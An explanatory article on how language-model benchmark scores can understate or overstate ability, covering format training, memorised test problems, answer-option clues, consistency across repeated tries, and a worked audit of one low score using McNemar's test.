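| 100% in four formats | 92.2% | 19.6% | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |

Expanding a random 30% of the questions gave 88% of the full gain in questions solved in at least one format, and 65% of the full gain in questions solved in all four. The 65% rose to 75% when Liu and colleagues instead expanded the questions on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most between formats. For Llama 3.1 8B, a random 30% gave about 94% of the full gain in questions solved in all four.

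The multiple-choice run is the most important control. It used the same source questions and the same total number of training examples as the random 30% run, but accuracy on open questions did not change. Both runs contained the same facts, so the 4-point gain in the random 30% run probably came from its variety of formats.

The "at least one format" column is easier to inflate. With three wordings of each version, a model that guessed on every true/false and four-option question would solve about 58% of the questions in at least one format. Much of the rise may also come from true/false statements, where training could simply have corrected a preference for one answer, as worked examples did on the logic task.

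Format training brought out some of GLM4-9B's knowledge, but most of its inconsistency across formats remained. Even full training raised the share of questions it answered correctly in all four formats to only 19.6%, a result that luck is unlikely to produce on any one question. GLM4-32B, a larger model from the same family, reached 26.0% with no extra training. On BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, full training raised GLM4-9B's accuracy by no more than 1.2 points in any format.

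Part of the reason may be that models do not draw on a single store of facts for all formats. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when facts became available during a model's original training. The model could typically use a fact in sentence completion at about 70,000 steps, in multiple choice at about 99,000, and in multiple-choice questions with a negation at about 868,000. When the model could already retrieve a fact in another format, it could also use it in multiple choice by the expected step 72.3% of the time, but in sentence completion only 31.9% of the time. Training on a new format may therefore both draw out a fact the model has already learned and teach it a new way to retrieve that fact.

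### Why newer models did better on MMLU

Developers also train models on test formats, whether or not they mean to raise a particular score. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task". It includes adding question-and-answer data to a base model's training text. It differs from cheating because the data need not include the test questions.

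They compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, some trained before November 2023 and some after. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted each model's accuracy *A* to

*A* = α max(0, log *C* − *c*) + θ*N* + *r*

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *c* is the point at which models begin to beat chance, *r* is the accuracy expected from guessing, and *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The number θ is how many points higher newer models score than older ones trained with the same computing power. It was about 7 on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the school mathematics test.

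Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same data before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained far more from this training, so the gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. A comparison of 36 chat models gave similar results, with the MMLU gap falling from 6.3 points to 0.1.

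Changing the format without any training gives better evidence of what the older models already knew. When the researchers scored MMLU in the cloze format, the newer models had no significant advantage. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use the cloze format, the newer models also had no significant advantage until the researchers listed the options with letters. The gaps then grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. For a given amount of computing power, the newer models were better at multiple choice but showed no clear sign of knowing more, so lettered options had understated the older models' knowledge compared with that of the newer models.

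Training also had a larger effect when its format was closer to the test's. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, while most of the training questions had four, and training reduced the newer models' advantage on MMLU-Pro only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. When the researchers removed wrong options until four remained, training reduced the advantage from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and the remaining advantage was no longer significant.

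The amount of training makes it harder to tell how much ability the older models already had. Without this training, they began to beat chance on MMLU at about the scale of Pythia 6.9B (6.9 billion parameters). After training on 64,000 examples, they did so at about the scale of Pythia 410M (410 million parameters). That many examples could teach some facts and reasoning as well as the format, but hardly all 57 subjects in MMLU. The GSM8K result is weaker evidence of existing ability, because 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a lot of school mathematics.

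*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) used the same effect to predict the scale at which later models would be able to do a task from a few examples in the prompt. It did this by training models that could not yet do so. It matters little for this forecast whether the training draws out an ability the model already has or teaches it a new one.

A model that fails to improve after training on the answer format may still have the ability being tested. In the study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, accuracy fell after training for the Qwen 2 models and four others. The researchers then switched to a lower learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. An evaluator who had tried only the original rate could have concluded that these models had no ability beyond what their earlier scores showed.

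### Training every model before ranking them

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended the method to 24 benchmarks and 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They trained each model separately for each benchmark, on up to 50,000 of that benchmark's training questions, and then ranked the models on its test questions.

The rankings became much more alike across benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put a given pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%.

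The researchers call a model's score after this training its potential. This is broader than latent competence, because a model trained on questions from the same benchmark can learn its subject matter and quirks as well as its format. But the extra training seems to explain little of how the base models ranked. Their ranking by how well they predicted ordinary text before the training agreed with their ranking after it, with an average tau of 0.78. For chat models the average was only 0.51, probably because chat training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while improving their answers.

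The ranking of models after this training is more useful to a company choosing one to train for its own purposes, but someone who will use a model unchanged needs its ordinary score. The method is also hard to apply to some commercial models, because their providers do not easily allow customers to train them.

### Chat training and knowledge of grammar

Chat training already gives a model extensive practice in following instructions and answering questions. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) asked whether this training changes what a model knows about language or only how well the model answers questions about it. They compared base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B on pairs of sentences in English, Chinese and German. In one pair, "The cats annoy Tim" is correct and "The cats annoys Tim" is not.

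The chat versions did significantly better than the versions without chat training when a prompt asked which of two sentences was better, but probes of the models' activations showed almost no difference between them. On questions about meaning, such as whether a whisk or a cup adds air to a mixture, chat training made little difference by either measure.

To allow for what a probe could learn by itself, He and colleagues also trained it on random numbers in place of the activations, and corrected the score:

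corrected score = score × (1 + (0.5 − score on random numbers) / 0.5)

A probe that scores 0.90 on the activations and 0.60 on random numbers therefore gets 0.72.

The results fit the idea that chat training mostly improved access to grammatical knowledge the models already had. But the probes scored 97% on syntax, compared with 56.1% for prompting. Because the probe scores had little room to rise, a real gain in syntactic knowledge could have gone unnoticed.

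### Rewards that carry no information

Reinforcement learning offers an extreme version of the random-letter control. In the usual method for mathematics, a model writes several solutions to a problem, software gives each a reward of 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Shao and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen models improved on standard mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. They also tried rewarding the answer format alone.

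Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so these gains looked like strong evidence of latent ability. Shao and colleagues suggested that training had brought out ways of reasoning that Qwen already had, such as working through a problem in code.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment. Random rewards clearly raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, but the same training either barely changed the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct or lowered it. The researchers suspected that Qwen had already seen the test problems. To check, they gave base models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models wrote the rest word for word.

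| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 problems after seeing only 60% of each problem's text, compared with 2.0% on LiveMathBench, which was too new to be in its training data. This is strong evidence that Qwen had memorised much of MATH-500.

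Wu and colleagues generated long arithmetic expressions at random to test whether random rewards still helped on unfamiliar problems. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. The researchers conclude that random rewards had led Qwen to retrieve memorised answers, and that strong mathematical ability cannot explain the original result.

That conclusion goes somewhat too far, because long calculations with fractions and decimals differ from competition problems in more ways than being new. Qwen may have had unused skill at competition problems but no unused skill at long arithmetic. Training with random rewards and then testing on new competition problems would be a fairer comparison.

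Their account of how random rewards work also fits both explanations. The training method is meant to keep a token's probability close to its old value, within 20% in their example. Under random rewards, the average push is upward if the probability falls below that range and downward if it rises above it. For a token that starts at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which a probability can't reach, so on average the training only pushes it up. A token that starts at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6 and usually stays between them, where there is no push on average. Random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already very likely to write, which could be a memorised answer or a sound method.

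### Baselines that start too low

The size of a gain also depends on how well the evaluator measured the starting score. Wu and colleagues found that putting problems in the chat template sharply lowered the scores of Qwen base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning was a return to the score it had without the template. The chat version, which had already been trained on the template, gained very little from the same reinforcement learning.

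*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested many models, using the same software and several runs for each. The models had been trained with reinforcement learning, mostly on correct rewards. One family of small models showed no significant improvement over the starting model, although its developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points.

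Gains over Qwen base models held up better, but most of the trained models still scored below Qwen's own chat version on MATH-500:

| Version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 64.3% | 20.7% | 8.7% |
| Trained with LIMR | 76.5% | 30.7% | 7.8% |
| Trained with Oat-Zero | 79.4% | 28.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen's chat version | 82.9% | 15.7% | 10.7% |

Two reinforcement learning methods, LIMR and Oat-Zero, raised scores on AIME 2024 by at least 7 points but made almost no difference on AIME 2025. Wu and colleagues found memorised problems in the 2024 test and none in the 2025 test, so memorisation could explain the difference. The 2025 problems were also harder for these models. Each test has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

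Comparing a model's score on one attempt with its best result in ten is another way to tell whether training drew out an existing ability or taught a new one. If training only makes a model more reliable at problems it could sometimes solve before, its single-attempt score should improve more than its best-of-ten score. This happened with DeepScaleR, a small model trained with reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, it gained 9.0 points over its starting model with one attempt and 0.2 points with ten. The model s1.1-7B, trained on worked solutions from a stronger model, gained 5.7 points with one attempt and 13.5 with ten, so it had probably learned to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

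## When the test format overstates ability

A benchmark can also give a model credit for answers it could not produce reliably or without help. Lenient extraction and test questions in the training data both have this effect. People who use a chat app may also get less accurate answers than the model gave when tested through the API. The test format can itself inflate a score, even when the questions are new and the scoring software extracts every answer correctly.

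### What the options add

A model that knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40 has an expected score of 70%:

0.60 + 0.40 × 1/4 = 0.70

As with GPT-3's MMLU score, reversing the calculation recovers the 60%: (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. But the formula corrects only for blind guessing. If the model can rule out two options on each of the 40 questions, its expected score rises to 80%, and the same correction gives 73%. With ten options, as in MMLU-Pro, blind guessing would raise the score only to 64%.

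Multiple-choice options can also let a model work backwards. A model asked which of 2, 3, 4 and 5 satisfies x³ − 2x = 21 can try each number without knowing how to solve the equation. If it makes a small calculation error, it can pick the option nearest its result.

The wording of the options can also contain clues. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) describes a question about which of four things would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction: a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle. A Gemini model that saw only the options chose the car engine, the correct answer, because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the car engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

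### Answering without the question

Hiding the question from a model shows how much the answer options give away. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to pick the correct answer from the options alone, then tested it on separate questions.

| Benchmark | Blind guessing | Trained model, question hidden |
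|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, version 2 | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, but a language model wrote the extra wrong options, which may have made them easier to recognise as wrong. These results show that the options contain clues, but not that models normally use them. Without the special training, Qwen3 4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro with the question hidden.

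Removing the questions that one model can answer from the answer options alone may not stop a stronger model from answering the rest that way. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, used 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3% right from the options alone. Ovcharov removed the questions that it usually got right, which left 8,128 and cut its score to 20.4%, below chance. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of the remaining questions right from the options alone, and Ovcharov found no sign that it had memorised the exam.

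A model can also score above chance without using clues, by favoring the letter that is most often correct. Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on the same 8,128 questions mainly because it chose A, the most common correct letter, 92% of the time. Moving the correct answer to each position in turn removes this advantage. GPT-5.6 still scored 26.5 points above chance after this correction.

Some of this success reflects real knowledge. One exam question asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and one wrong option has "various" instead of "minor". Anyone who knows the civil code may recognise the legal phrase without seeing the question.

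Balepur and colleagues found other signs of skill when they read the written reasoning of three models that had seen only the options. The models sometimes relied on superficial clues, but they also recalled facts, ruled out false statements and tried to infer the missing question. When the models tried to infer school science questions, their guess matched the real question 83% of the time if they chose the right answer and 9% if they chose a wrong one. This evidence is only suggestive, because written reasoning may not show how a model reached its choice. A high score with the question hidden means that the test also rewards something other than answering the question, but it does not prove that the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

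### Seeing the options before or after reasoning

Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks to find out when the answer options help. In one condition, the model saw the question and options and then reasoned. In another, it saw only the question and wrote a free answer. In a third, it reasoned about the question before seeing the options.

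They defined exploitation as the part of a multiple-choice score that neither the free-answer score nor blind guessing explains. With *k* options, this is

*E* = *A*_options − [*A*_free + (1 − *A*_free)/*k*]

If a model scores 60% with free answers and 90% with four options, blind guessing accounts for 10 of the 30 extra points, and *E* is the other 20.

Raman and colleagues report that models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning, and that reasoning models gained even more. OpenAI's o3 must have gained less, since it already scored 77.3% without options. Nearly every model gained more than blind guessing would explain. Picking the option nearest to its own answer accounted for only about 23% of the cases in which a reasoning model was right with options and wrong without them.

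The advantage mostly disappeared when models without built-in reasoning had to finish their working before they saw the options and then choose a letter immediately. Raman and colleagues conclude that, under this condition, multiple choice is a good guide to free-answer performance. The condition is harder to impose on reasoning models, because most of them start reasoning again when the options appear.

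To limit this second chance, the researchers replaced one option in each question with a statement that no other option was correct. In a quarter of the four-option questions, the replaced option was the right answer, which made the statement correct. Most reasoning models scored 2 to 15 points lower after the change. When the statement was correct, DeepSeek R1 70B chose it only 58% of the time and otherwise chose a wrong option.

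However, the inflation may be smaller than those 30 to 40 points. Raman and colleagues marked free answers with software that applied fixed rules, while a multiple-choice reply needed only the right letter. They excluded questions whose answers the software could not handle, but it could still reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

### Calculations with and without options

*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) addresses more of these objections with a comparison on 670 atmospheric science problems. Models either chose from four options or wrote a program to calculate the answer. The table uses a lenient standard that accepted any calculated value within 20% of the answer key.

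| Model | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Calculated answer | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 |

Faulty answer keys caused part of the gap between multiple-choice and calculated scores. The benchmark generated its problems from 67 templates, and 19 had defective keys. Removing those 19 templates raised the calculated scores by 6 to 18 points but the multiple-choice scores by only 2 to 6, because a model could still choose the listed answer when its own calculation gave a different one. The remaining gap was 12 to 27 points across all six models in the study.

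Having to write code probably explains little of the gap for strong models. On a separate set of problems, models that could program scored within about 3 points of each other with and without code. But the calculated version was stricter on problems with several parts, because in the multiple-choice version a model could earn the mark with one letter even if its program got one of the quantities wrong. The options also let some models reach the right answer after a wrong calculation. Their replies showed them calculating a value that was far off, noting that it was not listed, and choosing the nearest option.

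### Grading free answers against a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose replacing multiple choice with answer matching. The model is given the question without options and writes an answer, which a second language model compares with the reference answer.

They tested the method on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, where mathematics software could mark the free answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement with the software was 0.97 when Qwen3 1.7B did the matching. DeepSeek V3 reached 0.98 when given the reference answer and only 0.72 without it. Multiple-choice results for the same problems agreed with the free-answer marks at only 0.26. In 85% of the disagreements, the model got the multiple-choice version right and the free version wrong. Some disagreement would have occurred anyway, because the model answered each problem separately in the two formats.

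People graded four models' free-form answers to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. Recent models, used to check whether each answer matched the reference answer, agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Without answer options, accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell by more than 20%, and the best model scored 60%. The models' ranking also changed, so the options had not raised every score equally.

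Many multiple-choice questions make no sense without their options. Chandak and colleagues kept only the questions that two people judged specific enough to have a single answer. Without this filter, a model could lose credit for a reasonable answer to a vague question. The filter removed more than half of the questions and left a larger share of science and mathematics. The researchers did not test whether a model could get undeserved credit from the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

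### How large the difference usually is

Blind guessing can fully explain some gaps between multiple-choice and free-response scores. In *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test about tutoring videos, two models that scored between 56% and 60% with answer options lost 12.1 and 11.7 points without them. Guessing among four options on the questions they missed in the free-response version would add about 13 or 14 points. Models that saw the questions and options without the videos scored under 30%, so the options themselves revealed little about the answers.

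Multiple-choice tests overstate the ability of weaker models more, because those models have more questions they can only guess at. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that multiple-choice scores were higher than free-response scores by about 11 points for the strongest models and 21 for the weakest.

Answer options can also lower a score. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026), a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters judged the urgency of medical cases correctly 71.7% of the time in free text and 55.0% in multiple choice. Shuffling which letter went with which level of urgency raised the multiple-choice score to 69.8%, so the original layout had caused most of the difference. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six clinical cases in both formats. In 10 of the 42 comparisons, the model passed only in free response, and in 6 it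 passed only in multiple choice. With so few cases, that split could easily be due to chance.

### Art history in seven formats

Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza (2026) found much larger drops with *EduArt*, a benchmark of 871 art history questions from Italian school exercises and American exams. They tested twelve models on its seven formats, which include multiple choice, true/false statements, filling in blanks without a word list, and finding the wrong words in a text.

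| Model | Multiple choice | Score in another format |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.6% | 23.9% (filling in blanks) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3% | 6.2% (finding wrong words) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.5% | 58.7% (true/false) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.7% | 78.8% (finding wrong words) |

Spinaci and colleagues conclude that tests in a single format systematically overestimate what models can reliably do. Filling in a blank requires a model to recall a name that it might only recognise in a list. Blind guessing explains little of the overestimate, because with four options per question, correcting for it would lower a score of 94.6% only to about 93%.

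The formats also used different questions. More than half of the single-answer multiple-choice questions came from the American exams and were in English, while every question in the other formats was in Italian. A low score may therefore reflect harder questions or the language as well as the lack of answer options.

Some of the drops look more like a mismatch with the new format. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best at multiple choice but scored far below the twelve-model average of about 57% on filling in blanks. A lack of art history knowledge would not easily explain that. The need to recall an answer does not explain Gemini 3.5 Flash's result on true/false statements, because these require only a judgement and guessing would get about half of them right.

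The replies had to follow a strict JSON format, which could have lowered some models' scores. When Spinaci and colleagues also required a short justification, scores for filling in blanks from a word list changed by −35 to +41 points, depending on the model. But in the two formats where the Claude models did worst, no model's score moved by more than 17 points, so the justification requirement alone would not close their gaps of 71 and 88 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.8% at finding wrong words under these rules, so a model can follow them and still do well at that task.

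EduArt is therefore good evidence that a multiple-choice score does not predict performance in other formats, but weak evidence of how much the multiple-choice scores were inflated. To measure the inflation, an evaluator would need to ask the same questions in each format and have people read the replies that lost marks. Spinaci and colleagues published the models' outputs, so others can at least read those replies.

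### Right once and right every time

Even a free-answer score can overstate how much a user can rely on a model. Suppose two models each score 80% on a 100-question test, with one try per question. Model A always gets the same 80 questions right, while model B has an 80% chance of getting each question right on any try.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on a single try | 80% | 80% |
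| Right at least once in four tries | 80% | 99.8% |
| Right on all four tries | 80% | 41% |

Model B's single-try score understates the best it can do and overstates what it can do reliably. If *p* is the chance of success on one try, the chance of succeeding at least once in four tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁴, and the chance of succeeding all four times is *p*⁴. Unless *p* is 0 or 1, it lies between these two values.

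Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured this on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three variants that need the same skill. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

They used these six replies to calculate the chance that four drawn at random would all be correct. If five of the six are right, the single-try score is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid the wrong reply, so the chance of drawing four correct replies is one third. Multiplying these chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 replies are right.

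| Model | Single try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
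| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 replies had to be right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite resembles model B. Compared with its single-try score, it scored 15 points higher when at least one of four tries had to succeed and 16 points lower when all four did.

GPT-6.2 Astra is more like model A. Extra tries barely helped it, which means it got nearly all its failed questions wrong every time. These were about 11 of the 544 questions, spread over roughly 10 of the 136 families, which lowers its strictest score to 92.4%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model consistently failed, and the other half came from variation between tries.

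Kelly and colleagues argue that top models rarely fail these tasks from lack of ability, because they got at least one of the 16 replies right in nearly every family. That standard is too generous, because a model that counts the objects in one picture correctly may still be unable to count them in another where some are partly hidden. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with them than with text. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its strictest score by 42.4 points on mathematics and symbol tasks but by only 3.1 points on vision.

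Averages can also hide inconsistency between languages. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 questions in Persian and English and found no significant difference in accuracy between the languages. Yet each model got between 13.6% and 19.6% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other.

Kelly and colleagues chose the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* because at least one of several earlier models had failed them, so the 85.8% does not estimate how often these models would handle everyday questions consistently. The strict measure also magnifies marking errors, since one unfair mark can make a whole family count as failed, although a check found that only about 3% of the replies marked wrong might have been acceptable.

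The study has no equivalent figure for people. Four people each answered the original question in every family once, with 90.8% accuracy, and all four were right on 86 of the 136 questions. None of them answered the variants or repeated a question, so the study cannot show whether a person would be more consistent than the models.

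## A worked audit of one low score

This example uses invented numbers. A chat model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The prompt tells it to reply in JSON, with a short explanation and the letter of its choice. The harness credits 520 replies, marks 340 wrong and cannot read the other 140, so it reports a score of 52.0%. An evaluator who suspects that this is too low makes four checks, in an order fixed beforehand:

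| Check | What changes | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original run) | – | 520 | 52.0% |
| People re-mark the replies | The marks | 598 | 59.8% |
| The model reasons freely and formats afterwards | The prompt | 643 | 64.3% |
| A copy of the model trains on the format | The model | 646 | 64.6% |
| The model answers without seeing the options | The questions | 560 | 56.0% |

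Re-marking comes first because it leaves the replies alone, so any change in the score must come from the marking.

### The 140 unreadable replies

The evaluator can calculate the lowest and highest possible scores before reading any replies. If none of the 140 unreadable replies is correct, the model got 520 of 1,000 questions right, or 52.0%. If all of them are correct, it got 660 right, or 66.0%. So if the harness marked the other 860 replies properly, unreadable replies alone can't explain why the model trails a rival that scored 70%.

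Dropping the 140 unreadable replies and reporting 520 of 860, or 60.5%, assumes that the model was equally accurate on the questions where its reply was unreadable, and it may not have been. If only 20 of those replies were correct, its true score would be 54.0%, and if 130 were, it would be 65.0%.

In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B scored 66.1% on one multiple-choice task when unreadable replies were dropped, close to the 65.6% it scored when they reran the task with consistent prompts and grading. On another task, Gemma 4 31B scored 42.9% when unreadable replies were dropped, compared with 92.3% in the new run. An evaluator can't tell from a figure like 60.5% alone which of these cases it resembles.

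### Reading the replies

Two people read all 1,000 replies without seeing the original marks. Under a rule written in advance, a reply earns credit only if it settles on a single option, the correct one. Among the 140 unreadable replies, they find 90 correct answers, 30 wrong ones and 20 replies with no answer. They agree with the harness on the 340 replies it marked wrong, but withdraw credit from 12 of the 520 it marked correct, because it had picked up a letter that the model went on to reject.

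520 + 90 − 12 = 598

An evaluator who looked only for missed answers would have reported 610. Huang and colleagues describe a similar mistake in cleaning the questions for OpenTWBench. They had checked whether their filter for questions with missing figures removed good questions, but not whether it left bad ones in. When they reviewed all 148 subjects again, they withdrew another 2,180 questions, most of which referred to a missing figure.

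The evaluator can now conclude that the model wrote the correct answer to 598 questions under the original prompt, and that the harness's score was 7.8 points too low. This difference needs no significance test, because both scores describe the same replies. As an estimate for new questions of the same kind, 59.8% has a margin of error of about 3 points. Dropping the unreadable replies would have given a score close to 59.8%, but only because those replies happened to be correct about as often as the rest.

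The re-marked score is still the wrong forecast for a company whose program reads replies the same way the harness does. That program would receive 508 correct answers, because 12 of the 520 credited answers were wrong.

### Testing a change of prompt

Next, the evaluator lets the model reason and answer freely, then asks it to put its answer into JSON. The same people mark the new replies by the same rule. The model now gets 643 questions right. The new prompt's gain should be measured from 598, because measuring from 520 would include the 7.8 points that came from better marking.

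Each question has two results, one from each run:

| | Correct with the new prompt | Wrong with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with the original prompt | 573 | 25 |
| Wrong with the original prompt | 70 | 332 |

McNemar's test uses only the 95 questions whose result changed. If neither prompt were better, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a coin. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) illustrates the test with a case small enough to work by hand, in which a new method fixes eight answers and breaks one. The chance that nine coin tosses split at least that unevenly, in either direction, is

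2 × (1 + 9) / 2⁹ = 20/512 = 0.039

For larger numbers, a common approximation is the one that Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, used to compare two ways of scoring the same sentences. With *b* gains and *c* losses,

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The invented audit has 70 gains and 25 losses, so χ² = 44²/95 = 20.4, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. If gains and losses were equally likely, the exact probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 4 in a million, so chance is a very poor explanation. The net gain is 4.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6 to 6.4.

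The totals alone could not have shown this. With 245 gains and 200 losses, the score would still have risen from 598 to 643, but χ² would have been only 4.35, with a probability of about 0.04. The test also treats each question as separate evidence. If the benchmark asks five questions about each of 200 passages, the evidence is weaker than the calculation suggests.

Some answers change even when the prompt stays the same. In a retest for *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 flawed problems the first time and 8 the second, but its verdict changed on 7 of the 18. The evaluator therefore can't attribute all 70 gains to the new prompt, and can say only that gains outnumbered losses by more than chance would explain.

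Huang and colleagues saw similar turnover when they doubled a Qwen model's token limit on law questions. With the higher limit, the model gave readable answers to 130 questions that had lacked them, but its replies to 103 others became unreadable. McNemar's test on this split gives a p-value of about 0.09, and accuracy rose by only 0.21 points.

The 643 correct answers show that the model does better with this procedure. They do not show that JSON caused all of the original loss, because the procedure also gave the model more room to reason and a second request. They also do not show that the model had the 70 new answers before it began to write.

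### Training and hidden options

The evaluator then trains a copy of the model on 500 separate questions in the same two-step format and repeats the run. The copy gains 15 questions and loses 12. χ² is 2²/27, or 0.15, and the exact probability is 0.70, so there is no clear change. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 1.3.

This makes it unlikely that unfamiliarity with the format still lowers the model's score much. The model may still be able to answer some of the other 357 questions, because a poor learning rate, for example, can make training fail. The evaluator should keep 64.3% as the original model's score and not adopt 64.6% just because it is higher.

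The final check removes the options, assuming every question makes sense without them and the same people mark the written answers. The untrained model gets 560 right, so it now misses at least 83 questions that it answered correctly with options. Blind guessing could explain the drop. A model that knew 560 answers and guessed among four options on the other 440 would get about 110 of those right, for a total of about 670, which is more than the 643 the untrained model got with options.

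The totals therefore give no sign that the options helped more than blind guessing would. They don't rule it out, because the model may have used clues in some questions and chosen tempting wrong options in others. For someone who needs the model to answer unaided, 56.0% is the relevant figure, even though three other figures in the audit are higher.

### Why the plan comes first

An evaluator could choose which checks to run based on the result they want, and still report only accurate numbers. To get a high score, they could add the 90 missed answers, skip the check of credited ones and stop before removing the options, or to get a low score, they could report 50.8% without trying another prompt.

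Trying several prompts can also produce an apparent improvement by chance. If an evaluator tests ten new prompts that make no real difference and accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. Epoch AI tried several prompts and sampling settings with OpenAI's gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Those differences were not significant, and repeated runs of the same set-up varied by about as much, so publishing only the 80% would have presented chance variation as ability.

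One protection is to develop prompts on different questions from those used for the final score. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, calls failure to do this "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". It suggests experimenting on a handful of questions, tuning on about 70–80% of the rest, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final run. It also recommends that evaluators record every setting they tried and discarded.

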